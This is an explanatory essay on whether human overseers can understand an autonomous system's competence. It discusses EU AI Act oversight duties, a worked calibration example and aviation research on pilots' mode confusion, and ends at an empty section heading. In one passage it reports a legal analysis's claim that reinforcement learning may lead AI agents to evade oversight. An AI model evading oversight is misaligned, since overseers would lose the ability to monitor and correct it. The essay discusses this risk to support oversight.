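# Can a human overseer form an accurate mental model of an autonomous agent's competence?

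## What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer, and how understanding can be measured

Human oversight of automation means assigning a person, the overseer, to monitor a system while it works and step in when needed. The system may be an aircraft's autopilot, a car that steers itself on a motorway, or an autonomous AI agent, which is software that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, for example by sending messages, editing files or placing orders, without waiting for a person's approval at each step. If overseers checked every action, automation would save little work, so in practice they check only some. To choose well, they need a mental model of the system, which is an internal picture they use to predict what it will do and, above all, where it is likely to fail.

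Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades, often in aviation, whether people can form an accurate mental model of a system's competence. In Europe this is now also a legal question. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It requires that the people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk be in a position to understand what those systems can and cannot do. This assumes that a person can reach such an understanding, which seems a modest assumption for a machine that follows a few dozen fixed rules but is much less obvious for an agent whose abilities nobody has managed to list.

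### The duty in Articles 14 and 26

The central provision, Article 14(4)(a), requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to "duly monitor its operation". The stated purpose is "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". These quotations come from the consolidated wording in *Article 14*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

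Under the same paragraph, overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves; interpret the output correctly; disregard or reverse it; and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Understanding comes first in the list, and the other four abilities depend on it, since a stop button is of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to press it.

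The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer uses it under their own authority in the course of their work. Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system before sale, to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or to do both. The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

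If a software company sells a retail chain a program for ranking job applicants, the software company has to design the screens and instructions so that a recruiter at the chain can learn where the rankings go wrong. The chain has to choose a suitable recruiter, train her, and give her the time to check the rankings and the authority to overrule them. Neither company can make up for the other's failure, because a clear display doesn't help an untrained recruiter, and the chain can't teach her about limitations that the software company never investigated. The recruiter herself has no obligations under either article.

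Article 14 requires that overseers be *enabled* to "properly" understand the system, but the Act sets no examination, pass mark or other method for finding out whether a particular overseer does. Article 26 requires "necessary competence" without providing a measure of it either. Lawyers dispute how much "properly" demands, and the European standard that might settle the question is still a draft. At least on the face of the text, a provider could therefore meet its duty while the overseer badly misunderstands the system. Firms tend to offer weak proof of understanding, such as an organisational chart that identifies the overseer but doesn't show what that person knows. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams asked about Article 26(2) commonly point to such a chart and assume that it is enough.

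The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act set a stricter duty. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a working document on how to apply the proposal to a school system, reproduces the original clause. It required oversight measures to enable people to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, so that they could deal with signs of trouble "as soon as possible". The final text, which appeared in July 2024 after revisions by the Council and the European Parliament, replaced "fully" with "properly", limited the duty to "relevant" capacities and limitations, and dropped "as soon as possible". It also changed "as appropriate to the circumstances" to "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to weigh the effort against the risk.

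The change is easy to defend. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands a large neural network, so the 2021 wording arguably required something no provider could supply. But the new wording is vaguer. It gives no scale for "properly", and somebody has to decide which limitations are relevant. That is presumably the provider in the first instance, who may not know all of them.

*Translational model for Human Oversight measures* also records how people first tried to put the phrase "fully understand" into practice for AI-HOKS, a system meant to identify vocational students in Helsinki who might need extra support. It proposes that engineers describe the bounds of the data and build tests for unexpected outputs, and that teachers receive training in what to expect, how to notice the unexpected and whom to tell. It also suggests counterfactual explanations, which state what would have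 to be different about a student's circumstances for the system to reach another result. These measures all give teachers information, but none of them checks what the teachers have understood.

### The law after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the wording of Article 14; the Commission's consolidated edition marks every passage that the Omnibus added or changed, and none is in Article 14. But it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. For the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by the European safety laws listed in Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

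The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as one of its reasons. These standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management in the organisations that provide it. The rest were still under development.

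Even after the new dates, the duty won't apply to every high-risk system. If a provider lawfully put a type of system on the market before the cut-off, further units of that type are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A new Article 2(13) also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, for certain AI in regulated products where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which.

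The Omnibus did soften a separate duty that is easily confused with this one. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. It covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change. Providers and deployers formerly had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

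None of that changes Article 26(2). From the end of 2027, a company will have to give most of its staff some help in learning about AI, but the people it assigns to oversee a high-risk system must have the necessary competence. Neither duty specifies how a company should prove it has complied. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had already noted in *AI literacy*, when discussing the earlier and stricter Article 4, that the Act requires no certificate for taking part in training, though firms should document what they do.

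### Which agents the duty covers

Acting autonomously does not in itself make an agent high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category. A typical agent contains a general-purpose AI model and some kind of interface, so it counts as an "AI system". The additional duties of the high-risk chapter apply only "if the AI agent classifies as a high-risk AI system". Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires oversight measures commensurate with its risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

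A system's class depends on its intended purpose. It is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product listed in Annex I that must undergo third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is among the uses in Annex III, which fall under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its general introduction to the law, gives examples that include scoring exams, sorting CVs, scoring credit and assisting a surgical robot. An agent that repairs the code of a shop's website is therefore not high-risk, however long it works alone and however much damage it could do to the shop, but the same model would be high-risk if it were set up to rank the shop's job applicants.

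The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment that May, is the fullest official treatment so far of systems built from several agents. Where several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as one system. This expressly includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider could not avoid high-risk classification by having one agent collect applications, a second summarise them and a third score them. Parts of the system can remain exempt only if they are genuinely separable and their output does not feed into the examination of the individual case.

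The overseer therefore needs to understand the capacities and limitations of the whole chain, though the draft does not state this. Suppose each of three agents handles 95% of its items correctly, their errors are independent, and an error anywhere spoils the result. The chain then gets about 86% of cases right. An overseer who relies on the figure for a single agent will expect 5 failures per hundred cases instead of about 14.

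The European Commission also explains in the draft that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, which can qualify it for an exemption under Article 6(3).

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers sell them for nearly any use. In the draft's chapter on general principles, the European Commission says that such a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them, in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. A deployer who repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk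 use may legally become its provider, with the provider's duties.

If that reading holds, Article 14 will cover some agents that were never meant to have a fixed set of uses, and their providers will still have to enable people to understand the agents' "relevant" limitations. The reading may not hold, because the guidelines are a draft and will not bind anyone even when final, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover only classification. The Commission has promised separate guidance on the requirements themselves, including oversight.

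*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis from April, treats human oversight as one of the points where agents strain the Act, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) may lead an agent to evade oversight. It also points to drift in agents' behaviour while they are running, and concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Whether or not a court would agree, drift matters to the overseer because her mental model may be right in March and wrong in June without any mistake on her part.

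Much of the evidence on human overseers comes from aircraft and cars, to which Article 14 mostly does not apply directly. They are among the products listed in Section B of Annex I, which remain under their own safety laws. The European Union expects those laws to include corresponding requirements eventually. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. What pilots and drivers have and haven't learned about their machines is still the best long record of how well overseers can understand the systems they supervise.

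### Mental models and competence

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, describe mental models as internal representations that people form of a system as they interact with it, and stress that these are partial, evolving and sometimes wrong. They borrow a distinction between functional and structural models from earlier work on music recommenders. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model also includes how the system works inside. A driver with a functional model of cruise control knows which button sets the speed and that the car will then keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A driver with a structural model also knows that a radar behind the grille measures the distance, and may work out how ice on the grille would affect the system.

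Neither kind is yet knowledge of competence. A system's competence, in the sense that matters for oversight, is how likely it is to succeed at each kind of task in each kind of condition. (Article 26(2) uses "competence" for the overseer's own abilities, but from here on it refers to the machine's.) The Act defines a related term, "performance", as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose. That definition suggests a single figure, whereas describing competence takes a separate estimate for each combination of task and condition, and nobody has made most of those estimates.

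A structural model can supply some of the missing cells for simple machines, as with the ice on the radar, but the inference is far weaker for systems that learn from large amounts of data. A clerk may know that a language model produces text by predicting likely continuations and still be no better able to say which invoices it will misread. Structural knowledge can even mislead. In Rismani and colleagues' experiment, participants who had learned how a writing assistant worked understood it better but also handed in letters with more grammatical errors.

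Competence is also distinct from state. A machine's state is what it is doing now, including its active mode, the target it has been given and the step it has reached. Its competence is how well it can be expected to do that work. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and the overseer's screen shows each invoice as the agent opens it and a green light while the agent has permission to transfer money. She can follow the agent's state perfectly without knowing that it makes mistakes on credit notes. Conversely, a pilot may know exactly what an autopilot can do in each mode but be wrong about which mode it is in, a mistake called mode confusion.

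Article 14(4)(a) covers both state and competence, since an overseer has to monitor the system's operation and also understand its capacities and limitations. The machine usually holds its state in memory, so a designer can put it on a display, and the remaining difficulty is whether anyone looks at it and reads it correctly. Competence, however, is how well the machine would do over many cases, most of which have not happened yet, so somebody has to measure it before it can be displayed.

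### Calibration, discrimination and a hundred cases

A direct way to find out what an overseer believes about a system's competence is to ask her, before she sees the result of each case, how likely the system is to get it right, and then check whether it did. Over enough cases, this measures both her calibration and her discrimination. Calibration is how closely the success rate she expects matches the actual rate. Discrimination is how well she can tell the cases the system will get right from those it will get wrong. The two should be kept separate, as an example with small numbers shows, though people tend to combine them as "appropriate trust".

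An agent handles 100 cases. Ninety are routine, and it succeeds at 95% of them. Ten are unusual, and it succeeds at 60%. On average it makes 4.5 errors on the routine cases and 4 on the unusual ones, 8.5 in all. Overseer A expects it to succeed 91.5% of the time on both kinds of case. Overseer B expects it to succeed at 85% of routine cases and 55% of unusual ones.

| Kind of case | Number | True success rate | Errors | A expects | B expects |
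|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 95% | 4.5 | 91.5% | 85% |
| Unusual | 10 | 60% | 4 | 91.5% | 55% |
| All | 100 | 91.5% | 8.5 | 91.5% | 82% |

A's estimate of the overall rate is exactly right, and B's is too pessimistic by 9.5 points. A also understands the agent better if we measure understanding by the average gap between the expected and true rates across individual cases. A is off by 3.5 points on each of the ninety routine cases and by 31.5 points on each of the ten unusual ones, an average of 6.3. B is off by 10 points on the routine cases and by 5 on the unusual ones, an average of 9.5.

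Suppose A and B each have time to check ten cases and never miss an error in a case they check. B checks the ten unusual cases and finds 4 errors. A knows how often the agent errs overall but not which cases are more likely to contain errors, so A picks ten at random and finds 0.85 errors on average. A would have to check about 47 cases to find as many errors as B.

A standard measure of discrimination captures the difference. It is how often the overseer was more confident in the agent on a randomly chosen case it got right than on a randomly chosen case it got wrong, with ties counted as half. Guesswork scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. A scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. B scores only about 0.70 because more than half of the errors are in routine cases, where B, like A, can't tell which ones the agent will get right.

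Even the accuracy ranking of A and B depends on how the gaps are averaged. Many scoring methods square each gap before averaging, so that one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. Applying that method here, and taking the square root at the end to get back to points, gives 10.5 for A and 9.6 for B. The order reverses because of A's one large misjudgement, the 31.5 points on unusual cases. Anyone who reports that overseers are "accurate to within so many points" has made a similar choice of method, whether or not they mention it.

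Calibration still matters. Suppose a check takes one unit of effort, and an undetected error is as bad as spending five. Checking is then worthwhile wherever the chance of failure is above one in five. B expects failure in 15% of routine cases and 45% of unusual ones, so B checks only the unusual cases. This is the best policy available, with a total loss of 32.5 units (ten checks, plus 4.5 missed errors at five units each). A expects an 8.5% failure rate everywhere and checks nothing, for a total loss of 42.5 units.

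If the loss from an undetected error rises to ten units, the best policy is still to check only the unusual cases, for a total loss of 55 units. But B is too pessimistic about the routine work, expecting it to fail 15% of the time, so every case now seems worth checking and B loses 100 units. A still checks nothing and loses 85. B does worse than A despite knowing where the agent is weak, because B underestimates how reliable it is on routine work.

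A's single figure was also well calibrated only for last month's mix of cases, and A mistook that for knowledge of the agent. Suppose half of next month's hundred cases are unusual. The agent's error rate on each kind of case is unchanged, but it now makes 22.5 errors. A still expects 8.5. B applies the same two estimated rates as before to the new mix and expects 30, which is too many but closer.

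A provider can easily produce overseers like A by testing a system thoroughly, reporting one accurate success rate for the whole test and training every overseer to remember it. Such a report might well help a firm show that it had informed its people. But B's rough and somewhat unfair picture is more useful in most of these situations for detecting and addressing anomalies and unexpected performance, which is the purpose named in Article 14. A report broken down by kind of case would be more useful still.

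The cases in the example fall into two kinds that B can tell apart at a glance, an advantage real overseers often lack. In most work nobody has sorted the cases beforehand, and a case that looks routine to a person may be unusual for the machine.

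## Airline pilots and the flight management computer

Since the late 1980s, researchers have found that airline pilots use flight management computers well for routine work, but many cannot predict what the computers will do in less common situations. If people can form an accurate mental model of any autonomous machine, pilots should be able to form one of this computer, because they have better conditions for learning it than almost any other overseers have for learning theirs. The computer follows rules that engineers wrote down, and those rules change only when somebody changes the software. Pilots train on the particular type of aircraft, pass checks in a simulator and then watch the same system for thousands of hours.

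### How the computer flies the aircraft

An airliner's flight management computer calculates a flight path and can steer the aircraft along it. Sarter and Woods (1993) describe the Boeing 737-300's version in a report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Pilots can instruct it by typing a whole flight plan, with altitudes and speeds for points along the way, into a keyboard unit with a small screen, or by turning knobs on a separate panel to set one target at a time, such as a heading or an altitude.

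A mode determines which target the automation steers towards and how it uses the engines and the angle of the nose to get there. In vertical navigation mode, the aircraft follows the altitudes and speeds in the flight plan. In level change mode, it climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel, and in vertical speed mode it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. The pilots had at least five methods just for changing altitude. Abbreviations on one of the main flight instruments show which modes are active.

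The automation also changes modes without a command from the pilot. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the automation switches to a mode that holds that altitude. Other mode changes keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot in vertical speed mode chooses a climb so steep that the airspeed falls too far, the automation switches to level change mode, and the rate of climb may change sharply.

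Engineers call these indirect mode changes. Sarter and Woods reconstruct one that contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft comes within 200 feet of an altitude that the pilot selected earlier. The automation switches by itself to altitude acquisition, a mode for levelling off there.
2. The pilot selects a lower altitude. Outside the 200-foot zone, this only stores the new number until the pilot also pulls the knob.
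3. During altitude acquisition, selecting a lower altitude is enough to start another mode, open descent.
4. In open descent the engines go to idle, and the automation holds the selected speed through the angle of the nose. It disregards any altitude limits in the flight plan, so the aircraft may sink very fast.
5. The abbreviation on the display changes. A pilot who thinks he has only stored a number has no particular reason to look at it.

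The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover because the engines were at idle. Sarter and Woods inferred the pilot's belief from the aircraft's behavior, but the rule itself is not in doubt.

The pilot's apparent mistake at Bangalore was mode confusion. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, add that the crew discovers the mismatch only when they notice strange behaviour, sometimes after the consequences have begun. Mode confusion and automation surprise often occur together, but a pilot can be confused about the mode for a whole flight without being surprised if nothing exposes the mistake, and a pilot who knows the mode can still be surprised by what it does.

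### What pilots said they did not understand

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, asked pilots of the Boeing 757 whether it still surprised them. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that it did, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. It repeated Wiener's two statements and asked for descriptions of actual events.

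They received 135 replies. About two thirds of the pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a story to tell were presumably more likely to reply, so the percentages may be too high for the airline as a whole, but the stories are still useful.

The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, including 38 about how it calculates and follows its path. Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The three software versions in service at the time required different formats, so a pilot's mental model could be accurate for one aircraft but not for the next. A further 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded.

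One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without correcting the cruise altitude in the computer. Every part of the system then followed its rules, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the descent should have begun, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

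### Twenty pilots in a simulator

A questionnaire can only reveal gaps in their knowledge that pilots are aware of, so Sarter and Woods designed an experiment to test pilots on the problems behind the earlier complaints. It was published in a journal in 1994 and is also in the NASA report. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control. An observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did and how they answered questions during quiet parts of the flight.

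Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The group did much worse in unusual situations or when they had to predict what the automation would do next.

| Task | Pilots who succeeded, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Predict both of the main mode indications during the take-off roll | 5 |
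| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available on landing | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the computer holds speed in the usual programmed descent | 9 |

Pilots need to know how to leave the approach mode because air traffic control may order them to turn away at once to avoid another aircraft. Fourteen of the twenty pilots suggested at least one method that would not have worked.

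In an abandoned take-off below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. According to Sarter and Woods, 13 of them did not understand how the automatic throttle works during take-off, and the other 3 understood it but failed to apply what they knew. Of the 4 who answered correctly, one thought that disconnecting was simply standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

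### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Psychologists use the term "inert knowledge" for knowledge that a person can recite but does not use when it is needed. Sarter and Woods had already seen it while watching ten crews in training. A pilot could describe what the throttles do in a normal take-off but have trouble applying that knowledge to an aborted one. In this part of the experiment, though, missing knowledge was more common than inert knowledge, by 13 to 3.

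The difference affects how to test an overseer. The 3 pilots who knew the rule but did not use it would pass a written examination and fail in a simulator. The pilot who disconnected the throttle by rote would fail the written examination but pass in the simulator, because he would have stopped the aircraft.

Many of the pilots also seem to have been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots in general overestimate their understanding, because the experiment exposed more and worse problems than the earlier surveys had suggested. They were right to be cautious, since they were comparing one group's survey answers with another group's performance.

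*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, provides better evidence. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and asked why the automation had behaved as it did. Each pilot explained three of the five events, and 178 questionnaires were complete enough to use. The table shows, for each event, the share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations.

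| Event | Pilots with only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam that leads to the runway | 83% |
| Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude while it is levelling off | 49% |
| Aircraft ignores a turn command just after take-off | 48% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude restrictions during a programmed descent | 21% |

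An aircraft that approaches the radio beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it whether a person or an autopilot is flying, so pilots could reason from their own experience. That experience doesn't help them predict that an autopilot will not respond to a new altitude while it is levelling off. In the last two events, the flight management computer works from data and calculations that the pilots cannot easily see.

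The pilots did worst at predicting the missed altitude restriction, which is also the event that comes closest to testing whether they understand the computer's competence. To predict it, a pilot has to know more than which mode is active. The pilot has to judge whether the computer can bring the aircraft down in time from a particular position, height and speed.

Flying experience made no measurable difference to how well the pilots explained the flight management system's behaviour. Captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100, and captains rated the system as more reliable, predictable and understandable than first officers did. More experience apparently increased the pilots' confidence without improving their mental model, at least of these five events.

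Experience did help with some tasks in Sarter and Woods's simulator. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But pilots can manage most flights with a few familiar methods, and they rarely meet a situation that would expose a mistaken belief about the computer. When they do, the displays often give too little information to show the pilot what was wrong.

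The problem persisted in newer aircraft. Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more independence and authority. They first collected reports of surprises from its pilots, in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, and then simulated complete flights in a study published under the same title (Sarter and Woods, 2000). Mode errors and surprises still occurred in the simulation. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the A320's systems do more on their own and are more closely linked.

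### Whether pilots look at the mode display

The display of active modes is supposed to make up for a pilot's imperfect memory of the rules, but it can only do so if the pilot looks at it and understands it. Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested this in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches with the autopilot holding a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft sank below its intended path. Ten of the twelve did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well off the path.

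The two modes are easy to mix up. On one aircraft that Sarter and Woods discuss, pilots enter both kinds of target through the same display, where a descent of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as one of 2,500 feet a minute. Some pilots in their own simulator experiment made a similar monitoring error. When the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, its indicator disappeared from the instrument they were looking at, but they took several minutes to notice.

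In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used an eye tracker to find out where pilots look. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two American airlines flew a one-hour simulated flight and then took a test of their mental models. During the flight, they watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often did not check the display after selecting a mode, and often missed mode changes that the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode's abbreviation and still did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

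A gap in a pilot's mental model can look like inattention from outside. Nobody can watch every indicator all the time, and the modes seldom change on a long flight, so pilots need to look at the display when a change is likely. They can only know when that is if they know the rules. The pilot in the Bangalore example would have had to know about the 200-foot zone to check the display at the right moment.

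### Searching for mode confusion by computer

Because the machine follows fixed rules, a computer can look for possible confusions before anyone flies the aircraft. The method treats both the automation and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which are lists of states and the events that lead from one state to another. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites a strict definition in which mode confusion occurs when a formal relation fails to hold between two such descriptions, one of the system's safety-relevant behaviour as the operator senses it and one of the behaviour the operator expects. Roughly, the mental model must allow for anything the machine can do or fail to do.

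A simplified version of the Bangalore case shows how the search works. Suppose the aircraft starts in a descent that respects the altitude limits in the flight plan, here called a limited descent. The pilot knows that pulling the knob starts an open descent but does not know about the 200-foot zone.

| Event | State of the automation afterwards | State in the pilot's model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
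| Pilot selects a lower altitude, far from the old target | Limited descent | Limited descent |
| Pilot pulls the knob | Open descent | Open descent |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of its target | Altitude acquisition | Limited descent |
| Pilot then selects a lower altitude | Open descent | Limited descent |

The program starts with both machines in limited descent and tries every possible event. It then does the same from each new pair of states until no new pairs appear. When the aircraft comes within 200 feet of its target altitude, the two machines are in different states. This is harmless because the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, and it will. If he then selects a lower altitude, the automation is in open descent while he still expects the aircraft to stay within the altitude limits. The program reports this pair and the two events that led to it.

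A real autopilot has far more states. Twenty on-off settings alone give about a million combinations, which is too many for a person to check, but a program called a model checker can check them all. If both descriptions are correct, this complete search can also show that a particular confusion is impossible, which a simulator trial cannot do.

That condition is harder to meet for the pilot than for the autopilot. The method assumes that the pilot has one definite model, that someone can write it down, and that he always applies it. Wang and Pinto note that extracting an accurate mental model from a human operator is still difficult. Some of the studies they review avoid this difficulty by leaving out the pilot's beliefs and searching only for unexpected inputs that could trigger a mode. Mauro and colleagues' results suggest that pilots with similar experience hold quite different models,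 so a search based on one pilot's model may miss what would confuse another.

Inert knowledge, which a person has but fails to use when it is needed, is a further problem. Three of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied knew how the automatic throttle worked but forgot to disconnect it. The search would have found no mismatch between what they knew about the throttle and how it behaved.

One proposal in Wang and Pinto's survey relies less on inferring what pilots think. Researchers would draft a mental model from questionnaires, check it against the machine and refine it until they had the smallest model that is still safe. Instructors would then know the minimum a pilot needs to learn. If even that model were too large to remember, designers would have good reason to simplify the machine.

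### How common and how serious surprises are

Simulator experiments concentrate rare situations into an hour, so they cannot show how often pilots meet them at work. De Boer and Dekker used a survey that asked 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, with a median of 7,500 flying hours, about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts reported from the same survey that this happens to a pilot about three times a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights.

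In 90% of the surprises, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage to it. The researchers estimate that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

However, at an airline with 3,000 pilots, this small rate would mean about a thousand such experiences a year, or five hundred separate events if both pilots in a crew are always surprised together. The survey also leaves out every confusion that nobody noticed. Johnson and Pritchett's pilots, for example, would have had nothing to report if somebody had corrected the mode before the aircraft left its path.

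De Boer and Dekker used the answers to compare two theories of why automation surprises pilots. The first is that pilots trust it too much, because automation that usually works makes them complacent and they stop checking it. The second is that pilots are always fitting what they see into their current understanding, and are surprised when it no longer fits. They think the answers favour the second theory. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% did not trust the automation any less afterwards, and most had noticed the problem without an alarm or a colleague's help.

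Their evidence on causes is weaker. When asked what had caused the surprise, 63% of the pilots included a system malfunction in their answer. De Boer and Dekker argue that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft and read most of these answers as signs of a mistaken mental model. They may well be right, which would mean that many pilots mistook normal operation for a malfunction. But their survey included no check of what had happened in any of these events.

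### Better training, better displays or neither

Mauro and colleagues think airlines have often taught pilots procedures for operating the computer but little about how it works. They argue for teaching what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what happens when the aircraft reaches a target or fails to. Pilots would not need to know the underlying engineering. The finding that experience doesn't predict understanding supports this proposal, since it suggests that pilots won't learn these things on the job. Mauro and colleagues did not test whether the new training works.

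American regulators and airlines doubt that training alone is enough to deal with errors in using flight management systems. In a 2013 report that de Boer and Dekker quote, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team wrote of these errors that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". It thought that training could improve, but that such complex systems also needed other remedies.

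Sarter and Woods put more of the blame on design, although they also wanted pilots to keep learning after initial training. They recommended fewer and simpler modes, and displays that show what the automation has been doing and will do next. Regulators took design more seriously after an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, when the pilots and the autopilot were working against each other. The accident led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to set up a review of cockpit automation. The journalist Learmount reported at the time that there was considerable evidence that pilots often poorly understood what automation does. New American standards for the design of flight guidance systems followed in 2006, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

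A third view is that surprise is a normal part of skilled work with a complicated machine. The Dutch figures give this view some support, because most surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and the pilots usually noticed them without help. De Boer and Dekker still call surprises a significant safety concern, but they attribute them to the complexity of the system and its displays, and rarely to an individual's poor performance.

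The right remedy probably depends on the failure. Pilots who don't know that the throttle levers will advance again need to be taught this, and those who know it but forget under pressure need practice. When the only sign of a failed signal is that a symbol disappears, a better display would help more than another lesson. None of these remedies would prevent every surprise, but that may be tolerable if the Dutch survey is right that few surprises do harm, as long as somebody notices in time. In the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214, the crew noticed too late.

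More recent evidence gives little sign that the problem has gone away. In July 2024, the aviation news outlet AIN described a NASA newsletter of pilots' own incident reports (AIN, 2024). The most common crew errors were the same as in the past, and pilots still found vertical navigation overly complex and confusing, as they had in Sarter and Woods's survey more than thirty years earlier. Greater use of satellite-based routes and approaches had made the errors worse. These reports cannot show whether mistakes have become rarer per flight, because they leave out flights on which the crew understood the computer correctly or was confused without noticing.

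## The crash of Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) that the pilot at the controls had accidentally switched off automatic speed control because he had a "faulty mental model" of the automation.

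Sarter and Woods had to create unusual situations in a simulator, but the one on Flight 214 arose on a clear morning in an aircraft with nothing wrong with it. The flight recorders and the pilots survived, so investigators could compare, almost second by second, what the crew believed with what the aircraft did.

### The last ninety seconds

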